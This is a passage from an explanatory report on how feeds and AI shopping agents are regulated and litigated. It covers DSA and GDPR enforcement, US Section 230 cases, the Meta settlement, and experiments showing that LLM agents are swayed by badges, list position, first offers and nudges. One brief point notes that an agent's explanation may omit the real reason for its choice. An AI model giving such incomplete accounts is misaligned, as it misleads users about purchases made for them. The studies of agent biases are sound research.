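The clearest result so far concerns transparency. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), this was the first non-compliance decision under the Act. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users about who was behind an account, its ad repository was neither transparent nor reliable enough, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

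X had 90 working days to fix the repository and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. That period ended in spring 2026. The fine was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025), and the Commission did not base it on the revenues of Musk's other companies.

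These breaches were relatively easy to prove, because anyone can search an archive and see whether it works. The decision did not test how Articles 34 and 35 apply to a feed. The case over TikTok's ad repository produced a result another way, through binding commitments that the company accepted seven months after the preliminary findings. The commitments gave researchers an enforceable promise of a better archive and allowed TikTok to avoid a fine on that point.

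Researchers have had less success getting data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave them inadequate access even to public information. By then it had made such findings against four platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The DSA's route to non-public data opened only at the end of October, 20 months after the act fully took effect, because the Commission first had to adopt technical rules. Until then, academics studying TikTok's rabbit holes could not use that route to request internal viewing records.

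The audits are harder to judge because TikTok and the Commission disagree about rabbit holes. TikTok was among the first platforms the Commission designated as very large, in April 2023, and the duties begin four months after designation, so auditors should have examined its risk assessments several times before November 2026. If the Commission is right, the auditors either missed the problem or made recommendations that did not lead TikTok to fix it, but if TikTok is right, there was no problem to find.

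A company-paid audit is limited when the standard is vague. An accountant can check a company's sales figures against its bank records, but there is no agreed limit on how many weight-loss videos a feed may show in an hour. An auditor can confirm that TikTok has a dispersion model that staff documented and managers reviewed, and still not know whether users see less repetition. Isola's criticism of the risk report suggests that auditors should require a measurement of the sequences of videos that users receive.

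### When a recommendation counts as a decision about someone

The DSA deals mostly with risks to large groups, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives rights to individuals. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes about a person solely by automated means, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic refusal of a loan is a common example. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can contest it and ask for a human to step in.

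The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted on 17 September 2026, state that a recommender system's choice of specific content may sometimes be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably when it can have serious consequences for the person.

Under this cautious wording, most recommendations would not qualify. A cycling video, for example, makes little difference to Ana's life. But a long run of dieting videos shown to someone with an eating disorder might meet the test, and so might a system that keeps job offers from Ben. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so whether these examples qualify will remain open until a judge considers one.

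Article 22 would also be awkward to apply to a feed. A loan applicant knows about the refusal and can appeal, but Ben doesn't know which job offers he missed. A human reviewer could hardly reconsider each of the hundreds of videos that TikTok shows Ana in a day. The right would be more practical if the reviewer looked at the profile behind the choices, such as the inference that Ana is interested in weight loss.

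The EDPB's advice on the off switch is more immediately useful. Platforms should present the profiled and non-profiled versions equally and should not nudge people towards the profiled one. While someone uses the non-profiled version, the platform should not keep collecting data to profile them. Otherwise, if Ana switched off personalisation for a month, TikTok could keep collecting data about her and use it to personalise her feed when she switched it back on.

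### Slow enforcement

The Commission issued its preliminary findings on rabbit holes more than two and a half years after opening the case. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie objects that users remain exposed to the risks in the meantime. It notes that the DSA allows *interim measures*, temporary orders during an investigation, when users are at risk of serious harm. The Commission has also been examining possible rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 but had issued no preliminary findings on them when the group wrote.

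Some of the delay has a good explanation. Officials said they spent two and a half years building their investigative tools, and described the case as the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok also needs time to answer, and a court might overturn a rushed decision. If the tools work on other platforms, later cases should move faster. But a recommender system can change many times in two and a half years, so the Commission may rule on a version of the feed that TikTok no longer uses.

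The maximum fine is uncertain. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie puts it at around €10 billion, based on the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. With fines capped at 6% of turnover, that implies a turnover of about €167 billion. A maximum based on TikTok's turnover alone would be much lower, and neither company publishes its worldwide revenue.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation inspired this provision. It would be easier to enforce than Articles 34 and 35, because a regulator would need to show only which signals a feed uses, not whether the feed harms anyone or whether a safeguard works. Because of the word "solely", however, a platform could keep viewing time as its main signal, add a short questionnaire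 about children's interests and argue that it had complied.

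## US court cases on liability for recommendations

The United States has no federal law like the Digital Services Act that requires platforms to assess the risks of their feeds. People who think a recommendation harmed them can sue for damages, and states can sue under their consumer protection laws. Platforms usually cite Section 230 and the First Amendment in their defence.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) explains that Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling against the online service Prodigy. The New York court held Prodigy liable for users' defamatory posts as if it were their publisher, because it screened and edited its message boards. A service that left its boards alone would have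 been liable only for posts it knew to be defamatory, so the ruling penalised companies for moderating.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through awards of damages. It also protects editorial choices, such as a newspaper's decision about which letters to print.

Suppose Ben posts a video of a dangerous stunt, a platform recommends it to Ana, and she is injured copying it. If she sues the platform, much depends on whose speech the recommendation is:

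- If the platform only passed on Ben's video, Section 230 blocks the suit.
- If the recommendation is the platform's own expression, nobody else provided it and Section 230 does not apply. But the First Amendment may then protect it.

Even without Section 230, Ana would have to prove that the platform was careless or its feed defective, and that this caused her injury. In practice, Section 230 matters mainly because it often ends a case before the plaintiff can obtain the company's internal records, which may be the only evidence of why the feed showed her that video.

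### The question Moody v. NetChoice left open

The Supreme Court discussed feeds at length in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to laws in Texas and Florida. Withrow and Weissmann explain that Texas had tried to make platforms treat viewpoints neutrally when removing content, while Florida barred them from removing posts by political candidates. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Its majority opinion also gave guidance that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, called this guidance non-binding.

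In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority declined to address algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", as the Third Circuit later noted in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm's choices may depend on whether those choices follow the platform's own standards.

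The distinction is clear at the extremes. A company that demotes cruel posts is expressing its view that cruelty is bad, while one that ranks videos only by how long each user will probably watch them expresses little more than a prediction about that user. Most real feeds fall in between. X, for example, ranks posts by predicted reactions, but it chose to count copying a link 40 times as much as a like. A judge could treat that weight as an editorial judgement or as a way of measuring interest, and would need evidence about how the system works to decide.

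### A child's death and TikTok's For You feed

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's For You feed showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to make themselves pass out. She died attempting it. Her mother sued TikTok for negligence and for supplying a defective product, alleging that the company knew that the challenge was spreading and that other children had died, but kept recommending the videos to minors. A trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

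In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, revived the lawsuit against TikTok. Section 230 protects a platform only from claims over information provided by someone else. Under *Moody*, a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts creates its own expressive product. The court concluded that the recommendation was therefore also TikTok's own speech under Section 230, so the law did not bar claims based on it.

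TikTok conceded that the algorithm described in the complaint was indistinguishable from those in *Moody*, which made the court's decision easier. According to the complaint, the algorithm used Nylah's age and other demographics as well as her behaviour, so the court did not have to rule on a feed driven by behaviour alone. The court added that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. At that stage the judges had to accept the complaint's facts as true, and they did not decide whether TikTok was liable for her death.

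The step from the First Amendment to Section 230 is open to challenge, because a choice can count as expression under the First Amendment without making the chooser the source of the content under Section 230. A newspaper's choice of readers' letters is the editor's expression, but the readers still wrote the letters. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, argues that the court reached the right outcome on Section 230 through doubtful reasoning. MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* reports other critics' argument that the ruling leaves Section 230 with nothing to protect, because every service has to use algorithms to organise posts and so would lose its immunity.

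*Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns of a new "moderator's dilemma". If ranking posts exposes a platform to lawsuits, the platform has a reason to stop ranking them or to remove anything risky, much as Prodigy would have been safer not moderating its message boards.

Judge Paul Matey agreed that the case over the recommendations should go ahead, but relied on the wording and history of Section 230. In his view, the law protects TikTok for hosting other people's videos but not for distributing and recommending videos it knew could be harmful. This reading avoids the doubtful step, and a platform would not lose its protection merely by ranking posts. The case would instead depend on what TikTok knew and when.

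### A church shooting and Facebook's algorithm

In 2015 a white supremacist, Dylann Roof, murdered nine people at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. The church's pastor, Clementa Pinckney, was among the victims, and his daughter sued Meta under the initials M.P. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm promoted divisive content to keep people engaged and had shown Roof material that hardened his racist views.

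The Fourth Circuit, which covers South Carolina, upheld the dismissal of M.P.'s case in February 2025. She had presented the algorithm as a defective product, but the majority held that she was objecting to how Facebook sorted, arranged and distributed other people's posts, which is a publisher's work. The central argument, quoted in Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, was that M.P. could not show that the algorithm was unreasonably dangerous without also showing that it favoured one type of content over another, which made her claim about the algorithm a claim about content.

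The court added that M.P. would have lost even without Section 230, because she had not plausibly alleged a close enough causal link between Facebook's conduct and the murders. By M.P.'s account, Roof's radicalisation began with a Google search in 2012, three years before the attack. The link was much shorter in Nylah Anderson's case, where she allegedly copied a video soon after the feed showed it to her.

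Judge Allison Jones Rushing dissented in part because the complaint also mentioned extremist groups that Facebook had recommended to Roof. According to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*, she thought that a suggestion to join a group was Facebook's own speech, for which it could be liable. The majority answered that the complaint did not allege that Facebook had recommended a specific hate group. Rushing's distinction is narrower than the Third Circuit's because it rests on Facebook's own message to the user, and a post's position in a feed contains no words from Facebook.

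The Supreme Court declined to hear M.P.'s appeal on 6 October 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025) reports. It had also avoided the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Declining an appeal sets no precedent, so both rulings stand. Ana's case against the platform could therefore survive a motion to dismiss in Pennsylvania but fail in South Carolina. M.P.'s result is closer to the usual one, since the Third Circuit acknowledged that its view might depart from earlier rulings in several other appeals courts.

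### Claims about product design

Many plaintiffs now avoid this dispute by suing over features that are the company's own product and do not depend on anyone's posts, such as a filter that reshapes a teenager's face.

The largest such case began in 2023, when a group of states sued Meta over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. In 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out which claims survived in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. Because of Section 230, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had limited the unfairness claims to appearance-altering filters, features for restricting time on the platform, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function. The states could therefore go to trial without proving that recommendations are Meta's own speech, but their unfairness claims no longer covered how Meta ranks posts.

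The states also alleged that Meta had deceived the public, and Section 230 offers little defence against claims about a company's own statements. In 2021 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told Congress that he did not believe research suggested its products were addictive. A 2019 internal presentation stated that "addiction is common on IG". Meta argued that such denials could not be false because social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. The judge replied that a jury could understand the denials as ordinary claims about compulsive use, and she sent the case to trial in June 2026.

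Two juries had already accepted claims of this general kind in March 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Treating Speech as a Bug, Not a Feature* reports that a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over child safety, and that a California jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for allegedly addictive features. New Mexico had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason (2026).

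Critics doubt that design and speech can be separated cleanly. In a brief for a similar Massachusetts case, Volokh (2025) argues that a claim of unfair design is essentially a claim of negligent speech, which the First Amendment rules out. One test is whether the complaint would still hold if the feed showed different posts. A face filter or a weak time-limit tool could do the same harm in a feed of cooking videos, but a complaint that the feed showed too many weight-loss videos would disappear, so it is much harder to present as a complaint about design alone.

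### The August 2026 settlement

Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026, just over a week into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Reports of the total for Meta's settlements vary from $17 billion to $18 billion, mainly because some include Texas. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories is worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Together they make up the $18 billion Meta announced.

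Meta may never pay the full amount of roughly $18 billion. Meta (2026) puts the firm commitment at about $12.7 billion over ten years, or about $1.3 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $165 billion. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok introducing similar limits for teenagers and making matching payments, with half tied to each company.

Most of the new rules limit how long teenagers use the apps. By default, they get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and no access to either feed between midnight and 6 am. Fewer terms affect what the feed shows them:

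- Within four months of the settlement taking effect, Meta must offer teenagers a feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow, in chronological order.
- They must be able to turn off autoplay.
- Meta must keep its existing limits on age-inappropriate content and regularly measure how often teenagers are exposed to it.

These details come from the digital rights group EFF (2026), which adds that users must be able to reach the feed setting within three taps or swipes. The personalised feed stays on unless a teenager makes the chronological feed the default or a parent using Meta's supervision tools requires it. The X experiment suggests that switching may change little for existing users.

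The settlement also does not restrict infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). This is not surprising, since Section 230 had already excluded most of the feed from the states' unfairness case. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. New Mexico's attorney general objects that it lacks protections his state had won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

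### Who checks Meta's compliance

An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states must both approve, will review compliance every year for five years and report to a committee of up to six attorneys general from both political parties. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, and can speak to Meta's staff, whereas the reviewer in the housing settlement worked mainly from totals that Meta supplied.

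According to Bansal and Hendrix, Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it must produce a plan to correct any "material weakness" the auditor finds. The states can ask a court to enforce the terms. Private individuals cannot sue over a breach, although their own claims for past harm can continue. Most of the obligations last ten years, but the yearly audits will end after five unless the parties extend them.

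JURIST reports that the public will get summaries of the auditor's findings. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. Parents could then learn that Meta passed the audit but not how often its feed showed teenagers harmful material.

The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, welcomes the changes but wants outsiders to examine the underlying systems. It suggests that if a system's outputs disproportionately reach minors, the company should have to show that it is not using prohibited practices on them. That would base accountability on who actually sees the content, as the housing settlement does.

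### State laws on personalised feeds for minors

Some states have tried to regulate the feed directly. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors a feed based on data about them unless a parent consents. New York passed a similar law the same year. Under the Meta settlement, by contrast, teenagers get the personalised feed unless they or a parent choose otherwise.

NetChoice, the trade group from the *Moody* case, challenged the California law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block the feed rules for all platforms at once. Whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so a trade group could not argue the point for all its members together. The court did block a rule on showing minors the number of likes on a post, because it found that California had less restrictive ways to protect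 minors' mental health (Kosseff, 2026, *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*).

Meta then brought its own case in November 2025, arguing that the law stops it from giving 13- to 17-year-olds the same kind of curated collection of speech that the Supreme Court had protected in *Moody* (Meta, 2025). A company that relies on this argument has an incentive to emphasise its editorial standards, but in a damages case like Anderson's, evidence of those standards would help the plaintiff show that the recommendation was the company's own speech. In 2024, Justice Clarence Thomas complained that platforms claim responsibility for their sites when it brings constitutional protection and disclaim it when it could bring liability.

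### When the company's own AI writes the words

Section 230 is a weaker defence for content an AI generates than for content it recommends. The law defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. If a chatbot composes a false sentence about a person, its developer will find it hard to argue that someone else provided the sentence. That argument is stronger when the chatbot only repeats a web page.

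A defendant can win without Section 230 immunity, as OpenAI did in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make errors. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage, since the journalist quickly realised the claim was false and never published it.

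Nylah Anderson's mother would need TikTok's records to show why its feed recommended the video to Nylah, whereas Walters could show the judge the exact words he sued over.

| What the plaintiff blames | Example | Does Section 230 block the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting another user's post | The challenge video being on TikTok at all | Usually |
| Recommending the post | Anderson and M.P. | No in the Third Circuit, yes in the Fourth |
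| A feature that works the same with any posts | Filters and time-limit tools in the states' case | Not in that case |
| The company's own statements | Meta's denials that its products are addictive | Not in that case |
| Words that the company's AI composed | Walters | Probably not |

### The free-speech objection and its replies

Withrow and Weissmann oppose most liability for recommendations because they see regulating algorithms as regulating speech. They argue that choosing and ordering posts is editorial work, like a publisher's choice of what to feature, and that *Moody* confirms the Constitution protects it.

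They also expect liability to suppress lawful speech. A platform earns very little from any one post but could pay heavily for recommending the wrong one, so it would remove whatever looked risky. Their example is California's SB 771, which would have let people sue whenever an algorithm delivered content that violated the state's civil rights laws. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, presumed that the platform had acted knowingly. Even a moderation system that was right 99.9% of the time would make 350,000 mistakes a day on a platform with 350 million daily uploads, and each could lead to a lawsuit under a rule that strict.

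Another worry is that officials would decide what is true. A 2021 Senate bill could have made platforms liable for promoting "health misinformation", as defined by the US health secretary. Withrow and Weissmann are wary even of compulsory audits, because a government could use the findings to pressure platforms over lawful speech. They see some benefit in giving researchers controlled access to data.

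Kosseff applies the objection to the Meta settlement. He calls the settlement *jawboning*, which means using government pressure to obtain limits on speech that the government could not impose by law. The states got Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default after a court had blocked California's rule on the subject. Meta agreed to the terms, but it had warned that the litigation could make it liable for $1.4 trillion, and the users whose speech is affected were not parties. EFF fears that a state attorney general could use the settlement's terms on age-inappropriate content to press Meta to hide information about abortion or sexual health from teenagers.

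The fear of over-removal is most convincing if platforms are liable for every bad recommendation. It is less convincing under Judge Matey's approach, which requires the platform to have known of the danger. Some risk would remain, because anyone could try to get a lawful post removed by reporting it as harmful.

Another reply is that targeting is conduct. On this view, Ben speaks when he posts the stunt video, and the platform acts when it uses data about Ana to show it to her. The law could regulate that act without judging the video's content. The reply fits a feed driven purely by users' behaviour, a kind of feed that *Moody* did not rule on. But choosing who receives a message is also part of speaking, as when a campaign sends leaflets to undecided voters. And if the harm comes from what the video shows, a court can hardly assess that harm without considering the content.

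Another reply is that curated feeds are commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. Platforms rank posts to earn advertising revenue, but newspapers also choose stories to make money and keep full protection. Courts generally reserve the category for speech that proposes a sale, so the argument works much better for ads than for ordinary posts. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court let the city stop a newspaper from sorting job ads into separate columns for men and women. The newspaper argued that the arrangement was its editorial judgement, but the Court replied that discriminatory hiring was illegal and that the newspaper had no right to arrange ads in a way that assisted it.

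## AI agents that choose on a person's behalf

Newspaper readers could look at both columns of job ads, and people scrolling through a feed still decide which posts to open. An *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out a task of several steps for someone, can make that choice for them. For example, it can search for a product, choose one and buy it, and the person may see only the item it picked.

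*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes *assistance*, where the AI recommends a few products and the person chooses, from *delegation*, where the AI chooses and the person only approves the purchase. Some services do both. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, for example, compares products, fills carts and makes routine purchases. Amazon's Buy for Me completes orders at other companies' shops, and Meta's Muse can buy things with the user's approval.

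### One request, step by step

Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy the best wireless earbuds under $250 for her iPhone. This request is adapted from *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026). The steps below broadly follow *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that make recommendations, though details vary between services.

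| Step | What the agent does | How a commercial or learned preference can enter | What Ana sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query writing | Turns "best" into search terms, perhaps after asking a question | The question or the search terms favour some products | The question, but rarely the search terms |
| Retrieval | Gets candidates from shops and search tools | A shop ranks by profit, or a seller pays for a place | Usually nothing |
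| Filtering | Removes earbuds that cost too much or do not fit | A seller with incomplete product data drops out | Usually nothing |
| Shortlisting | Compares the remaining products | The model favours a position, badge or brand | A few products, or only the winner |
| Explanation | Writes reasons for the choice | The text omits a payment or the real reason | The text |
| Purchase | Picks a seller and pays | One shop pays a commission | The product, the price and a request for approval |

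The first step matters because Ana has not said what "best" means. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, notes that an agent pursues a stated approximation of what the user wants. The agent might look for long battery life and good reviews when Ana cares most about comfort. Asking her would help, but the choice of question can also influence what she buys, a risk that *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines. An agent that asks only about noise cancelling will tend to choose expensive models.

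Options dropped early are the hardest to notice. Suppose shops sell 400 kinds of wireless earbuds. The search tool returns 40, the filter leaves 25, and the agent shortlists three. If the search tool left out the best pair because its maker pays no commission, the agent won't find it even if it does everything else perfectly. Ana can check that her earbuds cost less than $250, but she can't see that a better pair was left out, just as Ben never learned of the training centre's ad.

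The agent's explanation is generated content, so it can describe the product accurately but omit why the agent chose it. If three pairs were equally good and the agent picked the one listed first, it might mention only the battery in its message to Ana.

### When an accurate shortlist leads to a worse purchase

Letting users make the final choice does not always protect them. Guo and colleagues show why with a mathematical model in which shoppers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out.

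In an invented example, premium earbuds are worth $200 to Ana, a mid-range pair $150 and a basic pair $60. When she compares two pairs, the prices stand out, and she counts differences in quality at only 80% of their true value.

- Without AI, her usual shop offers the premium pair at $120 and the basic pair at $20. The premium pair costs $100 more, and she counts its extra $140 of quality as $112. She buys it and comes out $80 ahead.
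- An AI assistant then finds the mid-range pair at another shop for $72, and the new competition lowers the premium price to $115. The assistant correctly shortlists these two. The premium pair now costs $43 more, and Ana counts its extra $50 of quality as $40. She buys the mid-range pair and comes out $78 ahead.

Ana is $2 worse off, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and her favourite became cheaper. An agent that chose for her would have bought the premium pair and left her $85 ahead. In the model, shoppers as a group can gain even when some lose this way. The result is theoretical and does not show how often real shoppers make this mistake.

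### The delegation spectrum

Abdollahpouri and colleagues, who work at Spotify, propose a *delegation spectrum*. It runs from decisions an agent can make alone to decisions that should stay with a person. A decision's place on it depends on three factors:

- *Preference specifiability* is how fully people can state in advance what they want.
- *Outcome verifiability* is how far software can check the result against objective facts, such as price or delivery time.
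- *Stakes* are how much a mistake would cost and how hard it would be to undo.

They rate some examples:

| Decision | Can state preferences | Can check result | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Pick a family health insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
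| Find a birthday gift for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

Ana's earbuds fall in the middle because an agent can check the price and whether they connect to her phone, but not whether they are comfortable. Finding a flat is closer to the human end. She can state a maximum rent and commute, but she may not know how she feels about a dark kitchen until she stands in it, and a lease is hard to undo. An agent could sensibly search the listings and book viewings, then leave the choice to her.

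These ratings are judgements, and the one for health insurance looks too generous. By the paper's rule, delegation works best when stakes are low, yet the ratings allow more delegation for choosing health insurance than for choosing a birthday gift. A person who picks the wrong plan may not find out until the insurer denies a claim.

The spectrum also describes the chosen item better than the rejected ones. Printer paper is easy to check on arrival, but the buyer still won't know whether the agent passed over the same paper at a lower price. Abdollahpouri and colleagues partly address this by proposing that evaluators measure *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen item is than the best available alternative. Measuring regret would require knowing what the alternatives were.

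### What agents pick from a shop page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what influences an AI agent's choices. The agent viewed a page of eight products, based on real Amazon listings and arranged in two rows of four, and put one in the cart. Its instructions described a shopper with no particular requirements.

The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", the shop's own endorsement. Because they assigned the tags at random, differences in product quality could not explain a tag's effect.

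To separate the effects, they fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U and

chance of choosing product j = e^(U of j) ÷ the sum of e^U over all eight products

A tag adds a fixed amount to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.897, which multiplied the odds by e^1.897, or about 6.7. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the tag raises the odds from 1:9 to 6.7:9, a chance of about 43%.

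| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored, but advertisers can still benefit because they also buy a better position. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by 3.4, while the sponsored tag multiplied them by 0.87, so a paid move to the top row would almost triple the odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel out.

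GPT-4.1 favoured the far-left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the page with a plain data list also made little difference, so these preferences cannot come only from how the models read a screenshot.

A shop that awards its own endorsements therefore has a strong influence over agents that trust them. People respond to such badges too, and the experiment had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether agents are easier to influence than people. The agent also had to guess what the shopper wanted. When the researchers told it to put price first, the endorsement had less effect.

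### The advantage of the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation built mainly at Microsoft, agents deal with other agents. A customer's agent searches for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, asks the businesses' agents about prices and services, receives offers and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the order meets every requirement:

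benefit = value of having the need met − price paid

If the order misses any requirement, the first term is zero and the customer has simply lost the money.

Depending on the model, agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%). Every model they tested favored the first offer, so a restaurant could win orders by replying faster, without better food or lower prices.

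Accepting the first offer harms the customer only if a better one would have arrived later, and another part of the simulation suggests that this happens. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

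The order of the search results, by contrast, had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both clearly favoured certain positions in the mock shop. In the shop, the agent chose from a single page, whereas in the marketplace the list was only a starting point for conversations. An order effect measured at one step therefore does not carry over to another, and an auditor who tested only the search results would have missed the larger bias.

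### Repeats on newer models

Tests from 2026 suggest that position matters less than it did, at least when the model reasons for longer. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of being inspected by less. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when the model was set to reason little. A company that reduces reasoning to save money could make its agent easier to sway without telling anyone.

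*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents that operate a screen respond to *nudges*, design features that steer a choice without removing any option. All six leading models tested, from three companies, were highly susceptible. Reasoning helped mainly the larger models resist options the page had preselected. Overall, it changed which nudges worked best but did not stop them from working.

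Counting how often a nudge changes a model's choice can also hide differences in strength between nudges. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) therefore measured that strength in money. They gave models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, two closely matched pairs of headphones and added one sentence to the description of one pair. Then they raised that pair's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, models chose the pair with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six such sentences, but the sentences' value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the headphones' price.

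The models would pay considerably more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for a pair that 1 out of 10 buyers returns. The first description was one of the sentences that most raised the price the models would pay, but both give the same information, so a user who read them carefully would have no reason to pay extra.

Any such profile can go out of date with the next software update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, an account of such tests on the marketing site Agile Brand Guide, reports a larger swing. GPT-4.1 picked one brand of phone case 63% of the time. Its successor picked that brand 5% of the time and another brand 95% of the time, although the makers of the first case had changed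 nothing.

### Ads beside an assistant's answer

Most of these experiments concern biases that nobody paid for. Companies also sell places next to an assistant's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collected what the main companies had published about this by May 2026:

| Service and seller | Where ads appear | How the company chooses them |
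|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Below the answer, for eligible users of the Free and Go plans | By relevance; personalised ads may also use past chats and reactions to ads |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Below the answer, with a line explaining the connection | From the whole conversation in that session |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary | Through Google's existing ad auction |

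Meta's documents described product discovery and ad targeting but disclosed no paid placement inside chats.

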